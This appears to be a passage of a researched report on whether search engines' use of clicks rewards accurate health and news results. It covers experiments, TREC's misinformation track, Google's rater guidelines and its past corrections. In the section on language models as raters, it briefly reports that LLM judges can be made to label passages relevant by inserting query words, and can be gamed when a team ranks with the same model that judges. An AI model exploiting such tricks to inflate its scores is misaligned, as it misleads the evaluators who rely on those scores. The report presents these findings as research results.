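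One group got results only from reliable sites, such as those of government health agencies. For four other groups, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the results came from anti-vaccination sites. A sixth group used ordinary Google. Participants who got a larger share of anti-vaccination results knew less about vaccination and were more afraid of side effects. The group with only reliable results was less afraid than every other group, including the one that used ordinary Google.

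Participants did notice some difference in quality. Likes made up 82.5% of their ratings of reliable pages and 64.8% of their ratings of anti-vaccination pages. This is the best evidence in these experiments that user feedback contains information about accuracy.

If a company ranked pages by the share of their ratings that were likes, the reliable pages would come first. If it ranked them by the number of likes, the anti-vaccination pages would come first, with 1,060 likes to 1,020, partly because participants saw more of them. Clicks also favoured the anti-vaccination pages. When these made up 40% of the results, they made up 52% of the pages participants opened. Allam and colleagues suggest that these pages looked more interesting, but the researchers had also listed them above the reliable ones, so position bias could explain the difference.

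A live experiment would have shown a smaller gap in likes, because each user would have seen only one version of the search engine. In the group that saw only reliable pages, 75.6% of ratings were likes, compared with 67.5% in the group that saw only anti-vaccination pages. A company that compared these figures would choose the reliable version but might think the other was only slightly worse. In an earlier experiment with 39 students, Allam and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction among students who saw only reliable sites, only anti-vaccination sites or ordinary Google. With so few students, they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

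The participants may have liked the reliable pages because they recognised the health agencies or already supported vaccination. If so, likes would help most on questions where most people start with the right belief, and less with treatments that people hope will work. In the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues, students who saw search results were right about 55% of the effective treatments and only 33% of the ineffective ones.

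### Searching to check a story

Media literacy programmes often advise people who suspect a story is false to search for it online. These people are probably more careful than the average searcher. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with people in the United States. They showed participants popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and had six professional fact-checkers judge the same articles.

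In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, participants rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

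In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's Google results. Google returned at least one link to an unreliable news site for 38% of people who searched about a false article, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching increased belief in false articles among people who got a substantial share of unreliable results. Among people who got only very reliable results, it neither raised nor lowered that belief detectably. The researchers did not assign people to reliable or unreliable results, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

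Aslett and colleagues think that many participants encountered "data voids", topics on which the search engine has little reliable material to return. Unreliable sites often copy one another's stories and share phrases that other outlets don't use. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among participants' searches for "famine", 63% of those that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that didn't.

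Clicks can't promote a correct page if the search engine has none to show. People who search for a phrase such as "engineered famine" have probably read the false story or one like it, so the clicks for that query come from an unusual group. More time may not solve the problem. In their third experiment, Aslett and colleagues used the same articles three to six months after publication, which gave search engines time to collect clicks and fact-checkers time to publish corrections. Searching still increased belief in the false articles by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 7.1 in the second experiment.

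Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, so it seems to have made people more trusting in general. Because most of the news people read is true, the added trust could still leave them with more correct beliefs overall, but it would not help a company find the false pages.

A company could warn users instead of changing the ranking. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes a Google banner warning that information on a topic is changing quickly, but notes that research on such warnings has found mixed effects.

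### A test that penalises false pages

Smucker and Clarke, two of Pogacar's co-authors, also helped run TREC's health misinformation track. From 2019 to 2022, the track gave research teams a shared test that penalized systems for returning incorrect pages.

The organisers supplied a large collection of documents and a list of health questions with known answers. In 2020, for example, the documents were news articles from the first four months of the year, and the questions were about whether particular treatments could cure or prevent COVID-19. Each team's system returned a ranked list of documents for every question. Assessors labelled documents for usefulness, credibility and correctness, and the organisers used these labels to identify helpful and harmful documents. In 2020, they also asked teams, as a separate task, to find all the documents that spread misinformation about a topic.

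The organisers scored each ranking with a measure called compatibility, which calculates how closely a ranking resembles an ideal list. They compared each ranking with a list of the most helpful pages and a list of the most harmful ones. A system's main score was its compatibility with the helpful list minus its compatibility with the harmful list.

The calculation compares the top of the two lists at each depth:

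*compatibility = weighted average, over depths k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of (number of pages that appear in the top k of both lists ÷ k)*

Suppose the ideal helpful list is H1, H2, H3 and the ideal harmful list is X1, X2, X3. Engine A returns X1, H1, H2. Engine B returns the same three pages in the order H1, H2, X1. For simplicity, the example stops at three results and gives each depth the same weight.

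| Depth | A, helpful | A, harmful | B, helpful | B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| First three | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Engine A's main score is −0.22 and engine B's is 0.78, although they returned the same three pages. The official calculation continues much further down the list and gives each successive depth less weight.

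A low harmful score means little on its own. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *H2oloo at TREC 2020* that a system that returned only irrelevant pages would have harmful and helpful scores of zero.

### How Vera ranks pages

Pradeep and several co-authors at the University of Waterloo built one of the track's most successful systems, which they later named Vera. It first uses BM25 to find 1,000 documents whose words match the question. A language model called monoT5 then scores each document for relevance. The researchers had trained monoT5 on about 500,000 queries, each paired with a relevant passage from Bing's results, and then on a medical subset of the same data.

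The next model reads the most relevant passage from each document and estimates whether it says the treatment works. Pradeep and colleagues trained this model on the labels that TREC's assessors had given to pages in 2019. They used "true" for pages that called a treatment effective, "false" for pages that called it ineffective, and "weak" for everything else. The model therefore learned to recognise what a page claims. It needed the correct answer, which TREC's organisers supplied in 2020, to determine whether the claim is right.

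Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, give the formula that combines the two models:

*final score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (chance that the page gives the correct answer − chance that it gives the opposite answer)*

The constant λ (lambda), which was 0.95 in the best runs, sets the balance between relevance and correctness. Suppose someone asks whether yoga cures asthma, and the system compares the blog from earlier sections with a page that correctly says it doesn't. The relevance scores and probabilities in this example are invented.

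| | False blog | Correct page |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Chance that the page says yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the page says no | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Final score if the system is told "no" | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Final score if the system is told "yes" | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Ranking by relevance alone would put the blog first. The system puts the correct page first by a clear margin when it has the right answer, but with the wrong answer it favours the blog even more strongly than a relevance ranking would, so the ranking depends on where the answer comes from.

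With the organisers' answers, the method worked well. The next table shows how Pradeep and colleagues' entries scored in 2020.

| Ranking method | Harmful score | Helpful score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.120 | 0.368 |
| Relevance model | 0.113 | 0.440 |
| Relevance model, question reworded to state the answer | 0.075 | 0.511 |
| Same, averaged with the model that reads each page's claim | 0.016 | 0.490 |

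The complete system's harmful score was 86% lower than the ordinary relevance model's, and its helpful score was higher. Rewording the question, for example from "Can X cure COVID-19?" to "X can not cure COVID-19", removed about a third of the original harmful score. This fits earlier evidence that the wording of a query affects which claims a search engine returns. *Vera* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's best entry beat the next-best one by 0.192 on the main score, a 68% improvement.

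The method also worked the following year. According to TREC's *Health Misinformation Track results*, a Vera entry that used the known answers had a harmful score of 0.031 and a helpful score of 0.254, compared with 0.153 and 0.203 for the same team's entry based only on relevance.

Better relevance ranking can make health misinformation more prominent. On the 2022 questions, Pradeep and Lin found that adding monoT5 to BM25 raised the helpful score from 0.193 to 0.284 and the harmful score from 0.149 to 0.194. monoT5 was better at finding pages that discussed the treatment, including pages that were wrong about it.

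### When nobody supplies the answer

In 2022, TREC's health misinformation track withheld the answers and asked teams to predict them. This came closer to real conditions, since a public search engine isn't given the answer to every question.

Pradeep and Lin first had Vera answer each question by reading the 50 most relevant web pages and choosing the answer with more support. TREC scored this method at 68% accuracy on 50 questions. Vera correctly answered yes to 84% of the questions whose answer was yes, but it also answered yes to 48% of those whose answer was no. White's searchers had also leaned toward yes, and a system that chooses answers by their support among web pages will tend to reproduce any bias in what people publish.

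The researchers then asked language models the questions without showing them any web pages. Each prompt said that the answer should reflect expert consensus and included eight example questions with short explanations. GPT-3 got 86% right. GPT-4, which wrote an explanation before answering, got 94%, the same as a competing entry that relied on people.

Using GPT-4's answers, Vera had a harmful score of 0.089 and a helpful score of 0.353. With perfect answers, it would have scored 0.080 and 0.360. GPT-4, a model from 2023, therefore provided most of the improvement that Vera would get from using correct answers instead of guesses. Even with perfect answers, Vera still makes mistakes, probably because it misreads some pages. In another automatic Vera entry that TREC scored in 2022, about 15% of the top ten results were incorrect and 64% were both useful and correct.

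The 94% accuracy comes from only 50 questions, three of which were answered wrongly, and Pradeep and Lin tested GPT-4 after the official competition had ended. TREC also chose questions with settled answers. When evidence is mixed or changing, a system that must choose yes or no will sometimes give a low rank to careful pages explaining that experts don't yet know. And when the language model's answer reflects a popular misconception, as every model's did in an earlier comparison about evening primrose oil and eczema, the formula will rank pages that repeat it higher.

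Other researchers now use language models to create alternative queries before the search begins. *Generating Effective Health-Related Queries for Promoting Reliable Search Results* proposes having a model write a short description of the information the user needs, then generating queries from that description. Across several datasets, these queries tended to find more helpful documents and fewer harmful ones than the users' own. A search company could do this without changing its ranking formula.

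*Content Curation for Consumer Health Search*, by Fernández-Pichel, Aragón and colleagues, describes an ongoing project at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain. The project combines search technology and language processing to detect health misinformation and study how people find and interpret health content.

### Where the systems get the truth

None of these systems learns the right answer from users' clicks. In 2020, TREC's organisers gave Vera the right answer. According to the University of Waterloo's *Creating new search systems to limit COVID-19 misinformation*, the system relies on World Health Organization data and verified information to decide which articles to promote, demote or exclude.

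Researchers have also tried other sources of evidence. Hashavit and colleagues built a model that infers the medical community's view of a treatment from the opinions in published papers and measures of the papers' impact. It was less prone to bias than the people in their study. Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Trustworthy Web Sources to Derive Correct Answers and Reduce Health Misinformation*, tried to identify trustworthy websites and derive the answer from them. GPT-4 instead draws on the text in its training data.

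Users' behaviour probably affects these systems indirectly. The monoT5 model learned about relevance from passages in Bing's top ten results, which Bing chose partly by using clicks. But this affects the part of Vera that finds relevant pages, which on its own also ranked harmful pages highly.

Some researchers have looked for signs of which answers are correct in users' behaviour. White found that the last satisfied click was right slightly more often than Bing's top result. The Waterloo students also did slightly better on their last clicks, about 55% of which were on correct pages, compared with about 51% of their first clicks. The experiment's design may explain this improvement, because students mostly worked down the page, and the third result was usually correct while the second was usually incorrect.

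The number of clicks may also help indicate whether someone reached the correct answer. Students who made correct decisions had clicked 3.73 times on average, compared with 3.02 for those who made harmful ones. Pogacar and colleagues suggest that the students who decided correctly may have been working harder to find the answer. A company could therefore give more weight to the choices of people who check several pages, but this would conflict with satisfaction measures in which extra effort counts as a bad sign. Guo's search game also showed the opposite pattern for queries, with failed searches taking more of them than successful ones.

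Abualsaud and Smucker found a much stronger relationship when they added up the time each student spent with correct information. Students who spent more time with it were less likely to make harmful decisions. But they could calculate that time only because they already knew which pages were correct. To find out which users' clicks to trust, a company would likewise need questions with known answers, and someone with medical knowledge to supply the answers.

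## Human quality raters and the correction of false results

Search companies hire people to make judgements that can't be drawn from clicks. Nayak testified that Google has about 16,000 quality raters around the world, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023). Raters need practice, experience using the web as ordinary people, and a thorough knowledge of Google's instructions, on which they take a test. They don't need to be experts in the subjects they judge.

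### What raters score

The instructions are in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a 182-page manual that mainly covers two ratings. One of them, Needs Met, measures how well a result serves someone who typed a particular query.

| Needs Met rating | When raters should give it |
|---|---|
| Fully meets | Nearly all users want one specific site or simple fact, and the result supplies it |
| Highly meets | The result is very helpful and, if it gives information, accurate |
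| Moderately meets | The result is helpful, and neither inaccurate nor out of date |
| Slightly meets | The result is less helpful, or serves an unlikely meaning of the query |
| Fails to meet | The result is off topic, incorrect, harmful or useless |

This scale combines relevance with accuracy. In one example, a result gives the wrong customer-service number for Air Canada. Google tells raters to look up the number on the airline's own site and fail the result. In another, a page claiming that Angela Merkel is Hitler's daughter fails even though it is exactly on topic for the query "who is hitler's daughter".

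The other rating, Page Quality, does not depend on the query. It runs from Lowest to Highest, based on how well a page achieves its purpose and how much people can trust it. Raters should give the Lowest rating to any page with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus, such as the claim that lemons cure cancer.

A TREC assessor could have graded the false asthma blog from earlier sections "very useful", and users might well click on it. A Google rater who notices that the blog is wrong should therefore fail it on Needs Met, and should also give it the Lowest quality rating because a reader who believed it might stop using an inhaler.

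Google makes some exceptions. A medical page can depart from the consensus and still rate highly if the user is clearly looking for an alternative viewpoint. A site the user asks for by name can get the top Needs Met rating even if its quality is very low. Small errors about trivial things, such as a celebrity's height, don't count as harmful.

Raters also compare whole lists of results. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a side-by-side test in which a rater sees the current results next to those from a proposed change and evaluates which pages are a helpful match for the query. This resembles a live experiment, except that the rater has written instructions and time to open the pages.

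### Judging accuracy without expertise

Google sets a stricter standard for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could seriously affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Evacuation routes for a tsunami clearly qualify, a weather forecast may qualify, and a list of music award winners probably doesn't. One test is whether a careful person would consult experts to avoid harm. In September 2025, Google rewrote the definition to name election and voting information, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content*.

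For these topics, Google tells raters to consider whether a page agrees with expert consensus and what experts in the field think of the website. A rater who can't evaluate a clinical trial can still find out whether a professional society recommends the site that describes it. Google gives the Cleveland Clinic as an example of a good reputation. It cites a Wikipedia article that ranks the clinic among the top four US hospitals and news articles that confirm this, and concludes that users can trust the site's medical information.

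Google tells raters to ignore website traffic figures because traffic is not evidence of a good or bad reputation, so a site can't earn a better quality rating just by being popular.

However, Google also tells raters to research a site's reputation by searching on Google. If Google's results about a supplement company are mostly flattering, the rater may give the company's site a good score, and that score may help to train Google's ranking. Google reduces this risk by telling raters to look for independent sources and distrust a site's claims about itself. It also tells them to give the Lowest rating to harmful misinformation, even on a government or university site.

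Raters score Google's direct answers as well as its links. The September 2025 manual includes examples of AI Overviews. Marie Haynes' *Google quality raters now rate AI Overviews* (2025) identifies three, one that slightly meets the user's need and two that fail to meet it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that these examples resemble Google's examples for older kinds of direct answer. A Google spokesperson described the update as minor and said it did not change the rating guidance, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025).

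An AI-written answer can therefore fail for being wrong, as a link can. One of the manual's examples of a failing direct answer is the claim that a man invented stairs in 1948. But raters base a direct answer's Page Quality score on the page that the answer links to, and judge the answer's own wording only under Needs Met.

### From ratings to the IS score

Google combines raters' judgements into a score from 0 to 100 called IS, for information satisfaction. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that IS is Google's most important measure of search quality and that its two main parts are relevance and the reliability of sources. To illustrate the scale, he said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point.

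Raters judge the results for a sample of queries. Google combines their judgements into a score for each query, then for the whole sample. One version of IS covers the top five positions, including direct answers. The first position gets full weight, the second half, the third a third, and so on (Oard, 2023, *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*).

Suppose an engineer proposes a change that swaps the false asthma blog with the correct page. The ratings below are invented, and the calculation is a weighted average.

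| Position | Weight | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (false blog) | 90 (correct page) |
| 2 | 1/2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 90 (correct page) | 0 (false blog) |
| 4 | 1/4 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 60 | 60 |
| Weighted average | | 38 | 64 |

The swap would look excellent for this query. But IS rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters notice it. If they missed the blog's error and gave the blog 95, and gave the correct page only 60 because it was cautious and dull, the same swap would lower the score from 75 to 65.

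The average can also hide serious errors. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* reports that Nayak used a sample of 15,000 queries as an illustration. In a sample of that size, correcting the asthma results would raise the overall score by less than 0.002 points. A dangerous answer to a query outside the sample wouldn't affect the score at all.

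### How ratings affect the ranking

Google has said many times that ratings don't directly affect where a page ranks. Tucker (2023), a member of its search quality team, wrote that raters help to evaluate ranking systems but that their ratings "don't directly influence ranking". In May 2026, Google's John Mueller said that the rater guidelines are not a guide to ranking (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2026).

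These statements are true of any single rating. If a rater gives the asthma blog the lowest score, the blog's ranking does not change. But Google uses large numbers of ratings to decide how its formulas work, which then rank every page, including pages that nobody has rated.

Raters' judgements affect ranking partly through the way engineers build signals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a call with Kim, engineers usually take data such as a page's content, its clicks and raters' labels, and fit a curve that turns the data into a score. Oard, an expert witness for the government, quoted Google's descriptions of six ranking components that it had trained or adjusted using ratings. They include RankEmbedBERT and Navboost, which uses clicks. Google chose Navboost's settings by trying to maximise IS, so raters' judgements help to determine how much users' clicks count.

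Ratings also help Google decide which changes to launch. An engineer can run a new formula on the sample queries and reuse existing ratings, so raters need to judge only the new results. When Google considered cutting Navboost's data from 18 months to 13, its tests included a side-by-side test and a live experiment, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). In the live experiment, Google mixed results from both versions into one list and used people's clicks to work out which version was better. Google found no meaningful change in quality and reduced the data to 13 months.

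Google's IS scores may overstate the quality of its results because Google also trains its systems on IS. Oard called this "teaching to the test" in his response to Edward Fox, Google's expert witness. Fox had found that retraining six components with less user data changed IS by only 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, compared with a gap of 3.924 points between Google and Bing. He concluded that user data explained little of Google's lead. Oard objected that Google had left many components untouched, that Bing doesn't train on IS, and that raters judged the results in a mobile format that put Bing at a disadvantage. The experts were arguing about quality as judged by raters. If the raters missed errors, more clicks could have made the results more or less accurate without changing IS.

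### When better pages get fewer clicks

Ratings and clicks sometimes give conflicting evidence about whether a change is an improvement. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google makes small improvements in page quality, its live experiments tend to look worse, which he attributed partly to clickbait. If Google moves a clickbait page down, some users still go looking for it, and the experiment records a loss.

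This is some of the most direct evidence from inside a search company against the idea that clicks reward accuracy. It describes a general pattern in the company's actual decisions rather than a single query. A company that kept only the changes that did well in live experiments would reject many that made its sources more reliable.

Nayak had a reason to play down clicks in court, but Google's internal documents contain similar warnings about clickbait. However, he was talking about small changes, and he said that page quality was good in the long term. Page quality also isn't the same as accuracy, because it includes things like the effort that went into a page, so users may have avoided pages because they were dull rather than because they were true.

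### What raters miss

Checking a medical claim properly can take hours. Google asks raters to spend a few minutes examining a page's main content and to research doubtful claims "to the extent the task time allows". It says harmful misinformation can be especially hard to identify because raters may need to do outside research.

The work is also poorly paid. In early 2023, the Alphabet Workers Union announced that thousands of US raters employed by a Google contractor had won a raise to between $14 and $14.50 an hour. Raters with such low pay and limited time for each task have little reason to look up a Cochrane review.

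Oard quotes a 2018 document in which Google staff warn that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular something is. A 2021 Google document adds that raters don't always notice when a query calls for recent results. Clicks can be better evidence in such cases. After the terrorist attack in Nice, people searching for "nice pictures" wanted news and photographs from the city. A Google system uses the last 24 hours of user behaviour and updates within about 10 minutes, so it can detect such a change long before raters could.

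Raters can also miss outdated facts. They often see a direct answer hours or days after Google created the task, so Google tells them to assume that real users see current information and not to mark the answer down for being out of date. This is reasonable for a share price, but the ratings won't show when an answer really is out of date.

Raters also disagree with one another. In a study of TREC's assessors, Ellen Voorhees found that when two people judged the same documents, they agreed on fewer than half of those that at least one of them called relevant. Yet search systems finished in nearly the same order whichever person's judgements she used. When a company compares two versions of its engine, random disagreements between raters largely cancel out, but mistakes that raters share don't, just as shared mistakes in clicks don't.

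Finally, the ratings depend on what Google asks for. Nayak called the guidelines Google's "product spec" and said they describe what Google wants search to be. Google decides which topics need the stricter standard, which sources show a good reputation and when a user is really asking for an alternative viewpoint. Raters apply those decisions, and Google can change them.

### Language models as raters

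Search companies have begun to use language models for some of this work. In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2024), Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft described collecting careful feedback from real searchers, choosing a model and prompt whose labels matched that feedback, and then having the model label results in bulk. They found the model was as accurate as human labellers and as useful for identifying the best search systems.

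Depending on the wording of the prompt, the model's agreement with TREC's assessors ranged from about 0.2 to just over 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even simple paraphrases changed the results unpredictably, so the researchers still wanted high-quality human labels to check the model against.

Later work found that language models are better at comparing whole systems than at judging single documents. Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues used a model to judge entries in a 2024 TREC track and found that it ranked the competing systems in much the same order as human assessors did. Charles Clarke, who had also worked on the caption and health misinformation studies, argued with Laura Dietz that models still couldn't replace people, partly because a team could rank its results with the same model that judged them and score well because the two agreed. Marwah Alaofi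 and colleagues showed that some models could be made to label a passage relevant just by putting the query's words in it.

These studies tested relevance, and Thomas and colleagues chose their model for its agreement with searchers. If the searchers believed the asthma blog, a model that matched their judgments perfectly would rate it highly too. A company could instead have a model check claims against expert consensus. GPT-4 did well on TREC's medical questions, so such a model might catch errors that a rushed rater would miss. The company would have to ask for this check specifically, because choosing a model for its agreement with users wouldn't make it check accuracy.

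### The main corrections

Google has changed its search engine several times after people noticed it was promoting bad information. These cases show who noticed the problem and whether clicks helped cause or fix it.

Kim started Google's page-quality team in about 2008 because of content farms, which paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes. Nayak, also according to the department's notes, connected the problem to Google's practice of judging a page's quality partly by how many pages linked to it. Advertisers built large sites of useless content to attract searchers and show them ads.

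A major correction, known as Panda, followed in February 2011 and noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries. Google's engineers later told *Wired* that they had asked raters, for example, whether they would give their children medicine prescribed by a site, then built a formula to recognise the sites raters distrusted.

One kind of user feedback matched the raters' judgments. Google had just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Google didn't use this data in Panda, but it found that the change addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. People who blocked sites were evidently good at identifying low quality, even though many others must have clicked on the same sites to make them profitable.

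**The Holocaust query.** In December 2016, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the *Guardian* that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page denying it on the white supremacist site Stormfront. Google changed its ranking within weeks. According to the US Department of Justice's notes, Nayak used the story to explain that a search engine should offer different kinds of result for "Michael Jordan" but not different answers about whether the Holocaust happened.

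He didn't blame clicks. The more likely causes are the wording of the query and a shortage of suitable pages. Historians rarely write pages asking whether the Holocaust happened, but deniers often do, so an engine that matches words will find the deniers' pages. The search term "engineered famine" caused the same problem in the study by Aslett and colleagues. Clicks may have helped keep the page on top, especially once news coverage made people curious, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

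**Project Owl.** In April 2017 Google announced a wider effort, known as Project Owl, against offensive and clearly misleading results. Ben Gomes, one of its search executives, estimated that such results affected about 0.25% of daily queries. Google adjusted its signals to favour more authoritative pages and gave raters new instructions, which it said included more detailed examples of misleading information, hoaxes and unexpected offensive results.

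Gomes's estimate helps explain why journalists noticed the problem before Google's measurements led to a change. Even if all those queries had scored 0 and Google had raised them to 60, the average score would have risen by only 0.15 points, less than a third of the value Nayak put on Wikipedia. Live experiments might not have helped either, since some people who click on a hoax are satisfied with it.

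**False featured snippets.** A featured snippet is a short answer that Google copies from a web page and displays above the links. In early 2017, reporters found some that were badly wrong. When asked whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, Google's smart speaker read out a conspiracy site's claim that he might be. As part of Project Owl, Google made it easier for users to report a bad snippet. Unlike a click, a report identifies a particular answer and can give a reason.

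In 2018, Google's Danny Sullivan described a mistaken snippet that said the Romans used sundials to tell the time at night. The page it came from matched the question's words well but didn't answer it. In 2022, Google announced that its systems had begun to check whether several high-quality sources agreed with a snippet. It also trained them to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?", and reduced snippets for such questions by 40%. Neither check relies on users' reactions to the answer.

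**Health rankings.** In August 2018 a large update to Google's ranking moved so many health sites up or down that the journalist Barry Schwartz named it the Medic update. Google said the update was general and did not target medicine, and no single scandal preceded it. In a 2019 paper on disinformation, Google explained that it gives more weight to expertise and authority when a query concerns health, money or safety. This ranking rule applies the same stricter standard that the raters use. Changes in traffic show that Google altered which sites it favoured, but not whether the answers became more accurate or whether clicks had caused earlier errors.

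**COVID-19.** In January 2020 Google began putting information from the World Health Organization at the top of its results about the new virus. Lehman testified that its engineers also rushed to teach its systems the new vocabulary. The problem was mainly that the systems lacked these words and few pages about the virus existed. Google had no long record of clicks on such searches that could have caused the problem or helped fix it.

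Employees, reporters and complaining users prompted most of these corrections, and the company then decided what to change. Some of the complaints were a usage signal, in the broad sense of feedback that a company can use. But they came from people who had recognised an error and reported it, which most people who click on a false page never do.

### Did the corrections work?

Independent tests since 2017 suggest that Google removed many of the worst results but left others. In 2019, Daniel Bush and Alex Zaheer of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared Google and Bing on a dozen queries and found far more disinformation in Bing's top 50 results. Both companies learned from clicks, and Google had many more, so the difference could come from Google's corrections, its larger supply of user data or something else.

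Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues searched for "coronavirus" on six search engines in February 2020. The engines favoured different kinds of source, including government sites and alternative media. The same engine could also rank its sources differently for identical searches made at the same time, so some users were more likely than others to see official advice.

The studies in earlier sections also found mixed results. Answers to medical questions were mostly correct, but many searches about false stories returned unreliable news sites. The remaining errors were concentrated where reliable pages were scarce or misconceptions were common, and a preference for authoritative sites helps least in those cases.

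None of these studies compared the same queries before and after a correction, so they can't measure the effect of any one change. Google could make that comparison using its old ratings, although those ratings wouldn't reflect errors the raters didn't notice.

### Authority and truth

Critics object that authoritative sources aren't always correct. In early 2020 the World Health Organization and US health officials advised healthy members of the public not to wear masks, and both later reversed their advice. A search engine that favoured official sites would have ranked the earlier advice above a blog that recommended masks. A small site may also be right about something that experts haven't heard of yet.

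Google has partly allowed for this. It tells raters to reserve the lowest rating for harmful claims that contradict a "well-established" consensus or have no reasonable evidence behind them, and not to apply it to questions that remain reasonably debatable. Raters also aren't supposed to mark down a small site because they can't find information about its reputation. But a rater with a few minutes may not be able to tell a settled question from an open one, and a formula that learns from ratings may simply learn to rank famous institutions higher.

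Accurate pages from reliable institutions can also mislead people, as the Mayo Clinic's page on melatonin and dementia misled one searcher. Raters would have good reason to score that page highly.

The objection is strongest where experts disagree or have little evidence. On long-settled questions, such as whether breathing exercises cure asthma, the institutions are much more likely to be right than a page that users like. This report also judges accuracy mainly by expert consensus, so it would tend to miss cases where the experts are wrong and the crowd is right.

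## Whether users left engines that gave worse results

A search company that overlooked its own errors could still face pressure to fix them if users left for a more accurate rival. People might choose the wrong page today and still notice, over several months, that one search engine gives them better results than another. They would then have to blame the engine for the bad answers and go to the trouble of switching.

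### Coming back after a good search

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Search Success on Search Engine Re-Use*, followed a large group of people through search logs to see whether successful searches made them more likely to return. Among people whose habits fluctuated around a steady level, recent changes in the rate of satisfying searches correlated moderately with changes in how often they returned. Among people whose habits were gradually changing, satisfaction and return visits rose or fell together. Some effects were stronger for a smaller search engine than for the market leader, so the leader may have had less to lose by disappointing its users.

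Hu and colleagues worked from logs, so they counted a search as successful if it appeared to satisfy the user. A search that led someone to believe the false asthma blog could count as a success, and that person could return to the same engine. The correlation also doesn't prove that bad searches drove people away. Starting a difficult project at work, for example, could make someone less satisfied and separately change where they search.

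An experiment can separate these explanations. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) noted that earlier research had relied on following users over time, and studied what happens when a search engine's results become less relevant. Because they studied relevance, even a strong effect would not have shown that users respond to accuracy.

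People also switch engines in the middle of a search. *Why users switch* (Guo, White and colleagues, 2011) lists several possible reasons, including dissatisfaction with the results, wanting broader coverage or verification, preferring another engine, and accident. Of these, verification is the most likely to reward accuracy. Someone who doubts what Google returned about yoga and asthma might check it on Bing. But careful people check correct answers too, so Google can't infer from a switch that its answer was wrong. And if Bing ranks the same blog first, the searcher may return to Google more confident in the false claim.

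### Google makes its own results worse

In 2020, Google tested how worse search results would affect its business, according to a 2024 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. For about three months, it degraded major parts of its ranking, such as Navboost and the system that handles synonyms. Quality fell by one point on IS, Google's score based on raters' judgements. Nayak expected removing Wikipedia to cause about half that loss. Global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%.

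The judge concluded that Google could make search significantly worse without losing significant revenue, and counted this as direct evidence of monopoly power. Google had also admitted that when it changes search, it doesn't consider whether users will switch to any specific rival. Nayak cautioned that if search quality fell further, many more users might leave at some point.

The loss looks larger in dollars. Google reported more than $162 billion in revenue from search and related products in 2022, and the same percentages of that would be about $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a year. A company would normally want to avoid losing that much, so the experiment shows some financial reward for quality, though a small one compared with the decline in quality that Google imposed.

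But revenue is an indirect measure of whether people left. Users who dislike the ordinary results may click on more advertisements, which would hide part of the damage. Three months may also be too short for people to change their habits or for a search engine to get a bad reputation. IS combines the relevance of results with the reliability of sources, so we can't tell from the published figures how users would have reacted to a fall in accuracy alone.

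### Habit and the default engine

One reason people stay is that many never chose their search engine. Every browser has a default engine, which it uses for words typed into the address bar unless someone changes the setting. The court found that about half of US searches went through defaults or similar placements that Google's contracts covered. Another 20% went through user-downloaded copies of Google's Chrome browser, which also uses Google by default.

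Many people don't know which search engine they are using, so they are unlikely to leave it over a wrong answer. In a 2015 study, Google secretly changed the search engine on 26 people's iPhones to Bing, and 12 of them didn't notice. Participants were interested in returning to Google, but not urgently. The sample was tiny, but a 2020 Google study also found that more than half of US iPhone users were unsure which engine their browser used.

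The effort of changing a setting also matters. In 2016, Google estimated that if Apple replaced it as the default search engine in Safari, Google would recover 70% of the lost searches on Macs but only 30% on iPhones and iPads, where changing the default is harder. Google's reputation would have been the same on both, so much of the predicted difference probably came from the devices.

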